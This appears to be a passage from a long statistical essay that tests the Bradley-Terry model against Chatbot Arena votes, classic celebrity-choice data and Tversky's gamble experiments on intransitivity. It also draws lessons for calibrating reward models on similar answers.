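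A method from Makur and Singh's earlier paper, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), could separate the two explanations. It pools each pair's results from both orders and reassigns them to the two orders at random, which removes any order effect but leaves other kinds of misfit in place. A second shuffle removes cycles by finding a cycle in the results and replacing it with its reverse, which is equally likely under Bradley-Terry. If the original Arena votes gave a much larger total than copies with only the order shuffled, the order effect would be responsible for the difference.

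A simpler method is to estimate the effect of position directly, by adding a constant to the log-odds that the answer shown first wins. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks language models on data analysis, controls for position this way. Statisticians use the same extension to model home advantage in sport.

### How large the misfit is

With more votes, the test can detect smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry curve. No real population of voters follows the curve exactly, so with enough votes every set of language models will fail the test. Because a rejection may reflect little more than the size of the dataset, an auditor also needs to report how large the misfit is and what it changes.

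Figures from Bakshi and colleagues show how far apart significance and size can be. In the 2024 log, the ratio of chi-square to its degrees of freedom was 1.71, when it should be close to 1. With 430 votes per pair, that is the ratio to expect if true win rates stray from the fitted ones by about 2.0 percentage points. In a 2025 release with about 90 votes per pair the ratio was only 1.13, but this works out to about 1.9 points. The evidence against the model is far weaker in the smaller dataset, and the misfit is nearly the same. (The calculation attributes all the extra variation to the scores, though repeat voters and changing prompts may account for some of it.)

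Part of the misfit follows a pattern that Thurstone's formula predicts when some impressions are more correlated than others, which Case V doesn't allow. Two versions of one language model tend to write similar answers, so impressions of them should rise and fall together more than impressions of unrelated models do. That makes the difference between them less variable, and a given score gap should then produce a more one-sided vote. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by adding a multiplier:

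log-odds of A beating B = m × (score of A − score of B)

They fixed the multiplier m at 1 for unrelated models and estimated one value for each kind of relation. They assigned the relations from public names and documentation before looking at any votes. These limits matter because a separate multiplier for every pair could fit almost any result.

| Relation | Example | m, 2024 log | m, 2025 release | A predicted 70% becomes (2024) |
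|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 76% |
| Sizes within one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 1.26 | 1.15 | 74% |
| Other models from one company | Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus | 1.12 | 1.17 | 72% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the 2024 result, and the 2025 release shows an effect in the same direction (p = 0.004). The effect is also visible without fitting any multipliers. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, but their records against shared opponents imply only 60.3%.

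The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted, and ties are more common between related models (about 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models). The table excludes ties. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, as it does in Arena, the 2024 multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

### Whether the misfit changes the ranking

Correcting for related models hardly changes the leaderboard. On the 2024 log, the corrected and uncorrected scores had a rank correlation of 0.9999. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average on Arena's scale, where a 400-point difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and no two related models with different versions or sizes swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the order.

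The misfit matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate from simulations that about 260 direct votes would give that rate to within three percentage points. An estimate based on scores from votes against other opponents would stay about 2.5 points off, however many votes the site collected.

Cycles seem to matter even less for prediction. Xing found a larger cyclic component in Arena votes than chance would produce. But when Bakshi and colleagues tried a model that allows cycles, it predicted new votes almost no better than plain scores did. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives each language model extra parameters for its correlations with the others, and that model also predicted almost no better. These models reduced the prediction loss by at most 0.02%,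 and they did worse than plain scores on pairs of language models held out entirely. The correction for relatives, with only six extra parameters, reduced the loss by about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better.

A small misfit can still reverse the order of two close competitors. Makur and Singh (2024) construct a case in which Bradley-Terry ranks one item above another, although the second would win slightly more often against the whole field. The misfit needed for such a reversal shrinks as the number of items grows. The two items in the example are almost tied, so the reversal would matter to someone who cares which model is first, but very little to someone choosing between good and bad models.

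Close contests also make rankings fragile, even when the scaling model fits perfectly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which language models rank highest. An auditor should not count that fragility as misfit.

### Style and voters

A fit test cannot detect a consistent preference for style, but such a preference can still move a model up the leaderboard. If headings and bullet points add 0.3 to the log-odds that voters choose an answer, and one language model always uses them, its score rises by 0.3, or 52 points on Arena's scale. A position effect produces misfit when the data record which answer came first, but it barely changes the ranking if each model appears first about half the time.

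Arena's remedy is to model the log-odds of a win as the difference in scores plus a weighted sum of the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena's method, interprets a gap of 100 points to mean that the higher-scoring model wins 64% of votes when the answers don't differ in style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same approach to Compar:IA, a French voting site. Since every language model also has its own score, the style weights have to come from variation within models, such as when a model uses more formatting than usual. But if longer answers tend to be more thorough, the correction will remove some real quality along with the effect of length.

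Differences between voters are harder to study because Arena's public data do not identify the voters. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) instead grouped about 89,000 votes by language, task and time. They argue that the overall ranking hides groups with coherent but conflicting preferences, and that language separates these groups best. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked 52nd for Afro-Asiatic languages.

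Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair of models, but the same share would cancel if every voter had the same 64% chance of preferring the better model. The rankings by language separate the models much more sharply than the overall ranking, but some groups may have as few as 50 votes, too few to link all 52 models. Small groups produce extreme scores, and seem easy to predict when the same votes are used to fit and check the ranking. Testing each language's ranking on new votes would show how much of the disagreement is real.

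Scores also leave out part of what voters report. Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Voters who choose "both are bad" are judging the answers against an absolute standard, which Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent because they have no zero point. If voters become harder to please, they can reject more answers from every model while the differences between scores stay the same.

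### A check that carries over to reward data

Bakshi and colleagues suspect that reward models also underestimate how one-sided choices are between similar answers. Developers often collect preferences between two answers from the same language model, which tend to be very similar. The evidence so far is mixed. In human comparisons of summaries, the multiplier for such pairs was 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24), but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

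A developer could check this without loops or repeated judgments. Using comparisons held out from training, the developer would fit a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the reward model's predicted log-odds, once for pairs of answers from the same language model and once for pairs from different ones. Good calibration produces a slope of 1, and a slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to even. For a group of pairs whose typical predicted preference is 62%, detecting a slope of 1.17 four times out of five takes about 4,600 comparisons. The developer also needs a record of which language model wrote each answer.

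## Nine celebrities: testing whether one dimension is enough

Voters on Chatbot Arena split more unevenly between related language models than the models' scores implied. Psychologists have known this effect for decades, and their standard example is an experiment that David Rumelhart and James Greeno published in 1971. It used the names of three politicians (Lyndon Johnson, Harold Wilson and Charles de Gaulle), three athletes (Johnny Unitas, Carl Yastrzemski and A. J. Foyt) and three actresses (Brigitte Bardot, Elizabeth Taylor and Sophia Loren). According to R Documentation's *Choice among Celebrities*, 234 participants saw the names in pairs and chose the person they would rather spend an hour talking with. Nine names make 36 pairs, so the full table holds 8,424 choices.

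The Bradley-Terry model, which psychologists often call Luce's model, fits these choices badly. *OptiPt*, the help page for a function in Florian Wickelmaier's scaling software, gives a chi-square of 78.2 on 28 degrees of freedom. If the model were true, the statistic would exceed 41.3 only 5% of the time. Every student judged every pair, and Bock showed that this makes the statistic too small, so the evidence against the model is probably stronger than 78.2 suggests.

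Nine of the 36 pairs contain two people of the same occupation, and these pairs account for nearly half of the total misfit. In eight of the nine, the students' choices were more lopsided than the fitted scores imply, by 2 to 13 percentage points. In the ninth (Foyt against Unitas), the fit is almost exact. Within an occupation, the log-odds of the students' choices are about one and a half times the gaps between scores. Bakshi and colleagues' multiplier for two versions of the same language model was 1.37.

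| Choice | Students | Bradley-Terry | Preference tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitas over Yastrzemski | 75% | 62% | 71% |
| Loren over Bardot | 79% | 72% | 80% |
| Taylor over Bardot | 71% | 65% | 72% |
| Johnson over Wilson | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| Loren over de Gaulle | 49% | 59% | 56% |

The last column comes from a model that allows for the three occupations.

### Paris, Rome and a dollar

Suppose a traveller has no preference between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, but chooses the Paris trip plus a dollar over the Paris trip alone 99% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, Paris and Rome must have equal scores, and Paris plus a dollar must score about 4.6 higher than Paris, the natural logarithm of 99-to-1 odds. It then also scores 4.6 higher than Rome, so the traveller should choose it over Rome 99% of the time. But an extra dollar would not settle the choice for someone undecided between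 Paris and Rome.

Making the dollar worth less doesn't help. If it adds only 0.001 to the score, the prediction against Rome becomes sensible, but the model then predicts that the traveller will turn down the free dollar almost half the time. The dollar's effect depends on what else differs between the two trips. It decides the choice when nothing else differs, but hardly matters between different cities because they differ in many more important ways.

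A different curve wouldn't help either. Carroll and De Soete (1991), in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, give the same Hawaii and Acapulco example and point out that it contradicts every model, including Case V, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. These models imply strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For items that differ in several ways, they propose a moderate version, which requires only that A beat C at least as often as the smaller of the two rates.

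The celebrity data meet some of these conditions but not others. Nine people make 84 groups of three. The majority choices contain no cycles, and all the groups satisfy moderate transitivity, but 34 violate strong transitivity. An auditor who checked only for cycles would have missed these violations. Fang and colleagues illustrate the limits of Bradley-Terry with rock-paper-scissors, where preferences form a cycle, but here the model fails even though the majority choices produce a consistent ranking.

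Some of the 34 violations may be due to chance, which can produce violations when items are close. The largest violation involves de Gaulle, Loren and Bardot. Students chose de Gaulle over Loren 51% of the time and Loren over Bardot 79% of the time. Strong transitivity therefore requires that they choose de Gaulle over Bardot at least 79% of the time, but they did so only 60% of the time. However, de Gaulle's lead over Loren was only six students out of 234. If the true preference slightly favors Loren, the three rates are compatible with strong transitivity.

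Comparing Wilson and Loren avoids this problem. If each person has a single score, whichever of the two scores higher should do better against everybody. But Wilson beat de Gaulle 59% of the time to Loren's 49%, while Loren beat Bardot 79% of the time to Wilson's 67%. Both differences are larger than two standard errors. They were found by searching the table, so the chi-square remains the proper test, but they show that no choice of curve could fix the misfit.

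### Elimination by aspects

Rejecting Bradley-Terry is more useful if there is a specific alternative. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, which treats each option as a set of features, called aspects, each with a positive strength. In this model, a person choosing among several options picks an aspect at random, with stronger aspects more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. The person repeats this until one option is left.

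With only two options, an aspect that both share can't eliminate either of them, so only the unshared aspects matter:

P(A beats B) = strength of A's unshared aspects / (strength of A's unshared aspects + strength of B's unshared aspects)

*Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides from Indiana University, applies this to the trips. Paris and Rome have aspects worth 1,000 each, and the dollar is worth 1. Paris with the dollar is chosen over Rome with probability 1,001/2,001, or 50.02%. When the alternative is plain Paris, the aspects the two trips share cancel, leaving 1 against 0, so Paris with the dollar is always chosen.

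If no two options share any aspect, nothing cancels and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry is therefore a special case, and the two models can be compared directly on the same data. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) also derive elimination by aspects by giving each aspect a random value from an extreme-value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel curve behind Bradley-Terry. For pairs, Tversky's formula is the same as an earlier one by Frank Restle, which Rumelhart and Greeno had tested against Luce's.

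The general model is too flexible to test without restrictions. Nine options allow 510 aspects, one for each group that includes some but not all of the options, and the table has only 36 pairs. In 1979, Tversky and Shmuel Sattath therefore introduced preference trees, in which aspects are nested. On a menu, for example, every beef dish is also a meat dish, and no dish belongs to both the meat and fish branches. For the celebrities, the tree has one branch per occupation. Each person has an individual strength plus a strength shared with the other two members of the branch, so the tree needs only three more numbers than Bradley-Terry.

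*OptiPt* gives Unitas an individual strength of 0.040 and Yastrzemski 0.016, plus 0.055 each for the branch they share as athletes. Against Johnson, Unitas's full strength of 0.095 counts. Against Yastrzemski, the shared 0.055 cancels, so the model predicts that Unitas will be chosen with probability 0.040/(0.040 + 0.016), or 71%. If the shared part counted, the prediction would be 57%. The students chose Unitas 75% of the time.

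The tree fits clearly better than Bradley-Terry, reducing the chi-square from 78.2 to 30.2, now on 25 degrees of freedom. A drop of 48 for three extra parameters is far beyond chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰). It is less certain that the tree itself is right. If the judgments were independent, a true model would produce a chi-square of at least 30.2 about 22% of the time. In a panel, though, the statistic should average less than 25, perhaps much less, so 22% is probably too high. The tree also still overestimates Loren's chances against de Gaulle.

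Naming an alternative in advance also makes the test more sensitive. If 50 students had taken part instead of 234, with the same underlying preferences, the general goodness-of-fit test would have rejected Bradley-Terry about 36% of the time, and the direct comparison with the tree about 75% of the time. The direct comparison is more sensitive because it tests only for the misfit that similarity would produce. These figures ignore the correlation within the panel. The gain depends on choosing the groups before looking at the choices. Rumelhart and Greeno had built the occupations into their list, so nobody needed to find the groups in the data.

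### Finding the dimensions from choices alone

Answers to a prompt don't come with occupations attached. Carroll and De Soete describe models that infer the structure from the choices themselves. In one of them, the wandering ideal point model, every item is a point on a map. For each comparison, the rater's ideal falls at a random spot in a bell-shaped cloud, and the rater picks the item closer to it. In the standard version this gives

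P(A beats B) = Φ( (score of A − score of B) / distance between A and B )

where Φ converts standard deviations of the normal curve into a probability. This has the form of Thurstone's full law, with the distance on the map in place of the spread that Case V holds constant. Two items that are nearly the same sit close together, so even a tiny difference in score can decide almost every choice.

Case V fitted the celebrity data poorly, and Carroll and De Soete found that a two-dimensional map did best among the spatial models they tried. One axis separates the politicians from the entertainers, and the other the actresses from the athletes. These occupational groupings emerged even though the software was given only the table of choices. The average ideal point lies closest to Johnson.

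The meaning of the dimensions is harder to establish than their number. The three actresses are the only women among the nine, so the vertical axis could represent sex or occupation. Carroll and De Soete suggest adding male film stars, female athletes and female politicians to separate the two. They also fitted a kind of tree that doesn't require the groups in advance, and it placed Bardot closer to the athletes than to the other two actresses. An auditor who extracts two dimensions from preference data and calls them "accuracy" and "tone" faces the same difficulty. To justify the names, the auditor would need some answers that are accurate but rude and others that are polite but wrong.

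The table also doesn't show whether the dimensions reflect variation within each student or differences between students. Carroll and De Soete treat the 234 students as repetitions of one another, so a moving ideal point could describe students whose interests shift from question to question or, equally well, a stable mixture of film fans and people who follow politics.

### Several attributes behind one score

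Items can differ in many ways and still fit on a single scale. If the weight raters give each quality stays the same across comparisons, each item's weighted total is a single number, and any model that depends only on differences between those totals satisfies strong transitivity. In Carroll and De Soete's models, a second dimension appears in the choices only because the weights, or the ideal point, vary from one comparison to the next.

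Research on sound quality illustrates the difference between dimensions of the items and dimensions of the choices. *Indirect scaling methods applied to the identification and quantification of auditory attributes* (Wickelmaier, 2005) used short musical excerpts played in mono, stereo and several multichannel formats. Of 91 volunteers, 78 took tests of hearing, spatial hearing and verbal ability, and 40 went on to the listening experiments. They judged which of two versions they preferred overall and, in a later experiment, which had more of a particular attribute. A related paper, *Relating Auditory Attributes of Multichannel Reproduced Sound to Preference*, reports eight attributes scaled from the pairwise judgments of 39 listeners.

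Wickelmaier chose paired comparisons over direct ratings because they can test whether a scale exists. A listener can rate a sound 7 out of 10 for spaciousness even if spaciousness is not a single quantity. Pairwise judgments can be inconsistent, so he checked them for consistency and compared the predicted choice frequencies with the observed ones. He notes that earlier studies had found Bradley-Terry too restrictive for complex, multidimensional sounds, so he wrote software for preference trees and elimination by aspects.

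His listeners' overall preferences still gave a reliable scale, and a few combinations of the attributes predicted it well, as one would expect if listeners combine what they hear fairly consistently. The prediction explains where the preference scores come from, but it does not show whether one score per version is enough, because a regression that predicts the scores already assumes the scale.

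### One flaw in an otherwise identical answer

For a reward model, the equivalent of the Paris case is a pair of answers that are identical except for one small flaw. Suppose A explains how to repot a houseplant, A′ is the same text with one misspelled word, and B is a different explanation that raters like exactly as much as A. Raters prefer A to A′ 97% of the time, since the misspelling is the only difference. Raters split about evenly between B and A′, because the misspelling hardly matters when the explanations differ.

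A reward model that learns the 97% scores A 3.48 above A′, and must then predict that B also beats A′ 97% of the time. The penalty can outweigh real quality. Suppose C is a more thorough explanation that beats B 80% of the time, a lead of 1.39. If C contains the same misspelling and the network subtracts the same 3.48, C falls 2.09 behind B. The model then predicts that C loses to B 89% of the time, though raters would almost certainly still prefer C.

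A real network also trains on comparisons between unlike answers, so its scores would be a compromise. The penalty for a small flaw would then depend on how many near-copies were in the training data, which is unrelated to how much people mind the flaw. Serious errors are less of a problem. If A′ told the reader to water the plant with bleach, it should lose heavily to every competitor, and a single score can represent that.

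In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) came closest to directly comparing one attribute with several. They trained two reward models from the same language model, using answers that annotators had rated on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One model learned to predict all five ratings and the other only helpfulness. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer, the five-attribute model scored 92.4 and the helpfulness model 93.0. The five-attribute model scored higher only in the category where both answers are good (85.5 to 84.2).

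A gap of 0.6 on a benchmark of this size could easily be chance. But even a large gap would be weak evidence about dimensionality, because the five predictions have to be combined into a weighted sum before the benchmark can use them. Wang and colleagues mention this as an inconvenience of the five-attribute model. With fixed weights, the sum gives each answer a single score, so it can't reproduce the Paris case any more than the helpfulness model can. If such a model did predict better, it would probably be because the extra ratings helped the network learn more about the text.

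Wang and colleagues also asked annotators to compare the answers directly, and found a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal. As in the dollar example, direct comparison may be picking up a small difference that separate ratings miss. Or the five-point scale may simply be coarse. Part of the figure may also come from how they combined the annotators' answers. Each pair had three to five annotators, who could not call a tie, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments. If five annotators all choose "slightly better" for one side or the other by flipping a coin, at least three must agree, so this method always finds a preference. With four annotators it finds one 62.5% of the time, and with three, 25%.

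Their data cleaning makes dimensionality even harder to test. They dropped the 10% of pairs with the most scattered judgments, and then the pairs whose average judgment was close to zero, 22% of the sample. This may well help a network learn, but it removes the pairs in which a second dimension would be easiest to see, because when two answers are good in different ways, raters who weigh those qualities differently will disagree.

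### Why accuracy misses it

Benchmarks such as RewardBench count how often the better answer gets the higher score. In the celebrity data, this measure hardly differs between a one-dimensional model and one that fits much better. Always guessing the majority's choice in each of the 36 pairs would get about 5,500 of the 8,424 individual choices right, or 65.3%. Guessing from the one-dimensional Bradley-Terry scores gets 5,474 right. Guessing from the preference tree gets only six more, 5,480, although the tree fits the data far better.

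Similarity mostly changes how lopsided a choice is, and only occasionally which side wins. The ranking hardly changes, as with related models on Arena. Switching from Bradley-Terry scores to the tree's totals swaps de Gaulle with Taylor and Unitas with Foyt, and leaves the other five where they were. A reward model can therefore be close to the highest achievable accuracy even when the gaps between its scores are badly wrong for similar answers. Those gaps matter when a developer uses the scores for reinforcement learning. Checking calibration separately for similar and dissimilar pairs would reveal the error.

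A fuller test could copy Rumelhart and Greeno's design. A developer would take three clearly different answers to one prompt and write two lightly altered versions of each, which gives nine answers in three families. Fifty raters judging all 36 pairs would make 1,800 judgments. If similarity mattered as much as it did for the celebrities, comparing Bradley-Terry with a preference tree would detect the effect about three-quarters of the time.

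Spreading single judgments over many prompts would cost less but could wrongly suggest that one dimension is not enough. Suppose the developer compares A with A′ on one set of prompts and B with A′ on another, and B is on average as good as A. B will be much better than A′ on some prompts and much worse on others, so the average rate at which raters prefer B to A′ moves towards 50% even if every rater uses a single scale. To separate this effect from the effect of similarity, the developer needs repeated judgments of A against B on each prompt as well.

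## Tversky's gambles: testing whether a person's choices are transitive

The majority choices among the nine celebrities contained no cycles, although one score per celebrity fitted the choices badly. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, listed seven experiments from 1953 to 1962 that had looked for cycles in the preferences of individuals without finding a significant one. He then tried to produce cycles, using items designed around a particular rule for choosing.

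Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in IQ scores. If two candidates are within three points of each other, the employer hires the more experienced one, and otherwise the one with the higher score. Candidates A, B and C have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and A has the most experience and C the least. The employer prefers A to B and B to C, but also prefers C to A, because their scores differ by four points. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

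### Five gambles and eight students

Tversky applied the idea to five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00. Each step from a to e added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so e offered an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. The expected value rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, where 1/24 is a slice of 15 degrees. Tversky expected that, between neighbouring gambles, some people would ignore such a small difference in chance and take the larger prize, but that they would notice the difference between a and e and choose e. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

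He didn't expect everyone to choose this way, so he screened 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session. Eight of them usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually chose e over a. These eight returned for five weekly sessions and chose 20 times, in total, between the gambles in each of the ten pairs. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember, and the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money after each session.

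Six of the eight produced cycles, all in the expected direction. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Another described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Because Tversky selected the students, the experiment doesn't show how common such cycles are. The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 new students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability, and 8 when he cut the steps in the prize to ten cents.

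### Three grades of transitivity

People rarely make the same choice 20 times out of 20, so a test of transitivity has to be defined in terms of choice rates. Tversky used weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The moderate form raises the minimum rate for A over C to the smaller of the other two rates, and the strong form raises it to the larger. The celebrity data satisfied the moderate form but violated the strong form.

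Bradley-Terry implies all three. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's score is at least as high as B's, and B's is at least as high as C's. A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger lead means a higher win rate. The same argument works for Case V.

Thurstone's model can violate the strong form when the spreads are unequal. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and raters' impressions of them vary independently. The spread is 0.5 for A and B but 2 for C, perhaps because C is a joke that sometimes amuses raters and sometimes irritates them. A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. The strong form requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time, but A does so only 83% of the time because C's variability makes its comparisons less predictable.

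The moderate form still holds, whatever the spreads and even when impressions are correlated. The difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, and the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the two standard deviations added together. A's lead over C, measured in standard deviations, is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two leads.

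A failure of the weak form is more serious. Tversky pointed out that choices satisfy the weak form whenever each item has a single value and people usually pick the item with the higher value, whatever curve relates values to choice rates. Changing the curve or the spreads therefore cannot account for a reliable cycle.

### A professor who changes buildings

Tversky tested the weak form by replacing each offending choice rate with 50% and calculating how much less probable this made the data. Five of the eight students violated it significantly. But he compared his statistic with a chi-square distribution, which is wrong for a hypothesis made up of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found only one significant violation. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) used newer methods and found three.

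The psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raised a more basic objection: a person can violate weak transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. Their example is a professor who meets a student three times a week. The student offers two of three places, and the professor picks the one closer to that day's classroom. Since the professor teaches in a different building each day, the order of the places changes:

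| Day | Places, nearest first | A over B? | B over C? | A over C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | yes | yes | yes |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | no | yes | no |
| Friday | C, A, B | yes | no | no |
| Share of "yes" | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Weak transitivity requires the professor to choose A over C at least half the time, but the rate is one third. Yet distances can't form a cycle, so the professor's order is transitive every day. In Condorcet's paradox, voters with consistent rankings can likewise produce a majority cycle.

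Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition, which any changing mixture of transitive orders must satisfy:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

We can see why by adding 1 for each "yes" in the first two columns of answers and subtracting 1 for a "yes" in the last. The total is 2 only when the answers are "yes", "yes" and "no", which form a cycle. A transitive order totals at most 1, because "yes" to the first two questions forces "yes" to the third. Every day in the table totals 1, so the average is 1 and the condition holds.

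With up to five items, some mixture of orders can reproduce the choice rates if this condition holds for every group of three, however the three are labeled. Five items require 20 inequalities. A companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), reports that a complete test needs 910 inequalities for six items and 87,472 for seven.

The conditions differ in how often A must beat C:

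| Condition | If the other rates are 70% and 60% | If both are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of orders | at least 30% | at least 80% |
| Weak transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 60% | at least 90% |
| Strong transitivity | at least 70% | at least 90% |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.8% | 98.8% |

Someone whose rates are 90%, 90% and 70% satisfies weak transitivity but breaks the mixture condition, the reverse of the professor's case. Bradley-Terry and Case V satisfy every condition in the table, so a clear violation of any of them counts against both models.

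### Two failures in 54

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the mixture condition to Tversky's eight students, six had choice rates that violated it. For most, chance could explain the violation. The clearest exception (p = 0.01) was a student who chose a over d 60% of the time and d over e every time. If d always ranks above e, then a must rank above e whenever a ranks above d, so at least 60% of the time, but this student chose a over e only 25% of the time. A second student was borderline (p = 0.05).

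They then repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois undergraduates, without screening them. The students judged Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a set of cash gambles that all had the same expected value, and a set with prizes such as movie rentals and coffees. They chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles in between. Of the 54 tests (one per student for each set), two showed a significant violation of transitivity, slightly fewer than the 5% that chance would allow.

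Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preference. But chance explains the two failures less well than their number suggests, because both came from the same student and both had p-values below 0.01.

The test's sensitivity to realistic violations is also unclear. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that it detects 77% of violations, but they drew these at random from all possible sets of choice rates that break the condition. Real violations may be much closer to satisfying the condition. A person who mixes some intransitive states with transitive ones may also produce rates that satisfy it, and then no amount of data would reveal the cycles.

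### Separating errors from changes of mind

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) extended this last criticism to every test that uses choice rates alone. Suppose someone judges all three pairs of A, B and C in each of 100 blocks of trials. In 66 blocks the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 all three preferences are reversed, so every block contains a cycle. But the person chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%. These rates are almost identical to the professor's, and they satisfy the mixture condition (0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98). A researcher has to record which choices each person made together to tell the two apart.

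The mixture condition can also reject someone who is transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second professor with rates of 90%, 90% and 70%, and argue that a changing order of preference among places could not produce them. In a later paper, Birnbaum shows that the same rates can come from one fixed order and some mistakes. A person who always prefers A to B to C will produce exactly these rates by picking the wrong item 10% of the time in the first two pairs and 30% of the time in the third.

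Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's real preferences stay fixed during a short session but may change between sessions. Each choice also has an error rate, e, below 50%. The experimenter presents every pair at least twice per session, and treats a different answer the second time as an error. The chance of such a reversal is

2e(1 − e)

since it takes one error and one correct response, in either order. If 18% of repeated choices reverse, the error rate is 10%.

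Repetition can separate people whose overall choice rates are the same. Imagine three people who each choose A over B 70% of the time:

- One makes an independent 70–30 choice on every trial and reverses 42% of the time within a session.
- One truly prefers A in 75% of sessions and makes errors 10% of the time, which gives 18% reversals.
- One truly prefers A in 70% of sessions and never makes an error, so never reverses.

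The first case remains ambiguous because a person who always prefers A but makes errors 30% of the time would also reverse their choice 42% of the time.

Three pairs allow eight possible patterns of choice, six transitive and two cyclic. The true-and-error model estimates how often each pattern was the person's real preference, along with an error rate for each pair. A researcher can then test whether the cycles are ever real preferences by checking how much worse the model fits without them.

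Regenwetter and colleagues' test assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, and Birnbaum also found evidence against this. For 15 of their 18 students, choices made close together agreed more than choices made far apart, so preferences seem to have drifted. Regenwetter and others disputed a later version of this analysis, and Birnbaum rejects their objections. Wrongly assuming independence can make the test too lenient. If someone keeps one transitive order within each block and makes no errors, the observed choice rates can't violate the mixture condition even by chance, but the test still allows for chance violations, much as Mosteller's does when the same panel judges every pair.

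Even so, Birnbaum agreed that there was very little evidence for the kind of intransitivity Tversky had reported. One of Regenwetter and colleagues' students showed a cycle among four of the gambles in 12 of 20 repetitions, yet passed their test at p = 0.09. Birnbaum was unsure whether this cycle was real, and there are five ways to pick four gambles from five, which gives a cycle more chances to appear by luck. In an earlier experiment with similar gambles, *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) estimated that only about 1% of participants were truly intransitive on one set of three gambles.

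### Some people do choose in cycles

Later work makes a stronger case that a minority of people are intransitive. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed usable choices from 90 people across Tversky's data and four replications. For 41 of them, the best-supported model violated weak transitivity, and for 26 of those 41 it also violated the mixture condition. These shares don't estimate how common cycles are in general, because two of the five experiments screened their participants.

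The comparison also favoured models built for these particular gambles. Ranyard and colleagues' models have two or three adjustable numbers, while the general transitive models allow a huge range of choice rates. When both kinds of model fit the data, a Bayesian comparison like theirs gives the more specific one a higher score.

Ranyard and colleagues also made predictions that are harder to dismiss. In two of the replications, they used a separate set of choices by the same people to predict who would violate weak transitivity in the main set. Their analysis supported a violation for 10 of the 16 people they had picked out and for 5 of the other 31. The pattern is therefore a fairly stable trait of certain people. It is less certain whether the pattern reflects real cycles or a stable mixture of orders, since the professor's mixture would also produce it every week.

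Tversky's particular rule did worse. A model in which people switch abruptly at a threshold was the better account for only four of the 41, while one in which preference shifts steadily as the gambles get further apart was better for 31. Ignoring small differences is just one extreme way to produce a cycle. Tversky proved that if people compare items on three or more qualities, one at a time, and add up the advantages, their choices are certain to be transitive only if every advantage counts in exact proportion to its size. For example, if a large gap in price counts for more than twice as much as a gap half its size, some set of items will produce a cycle.

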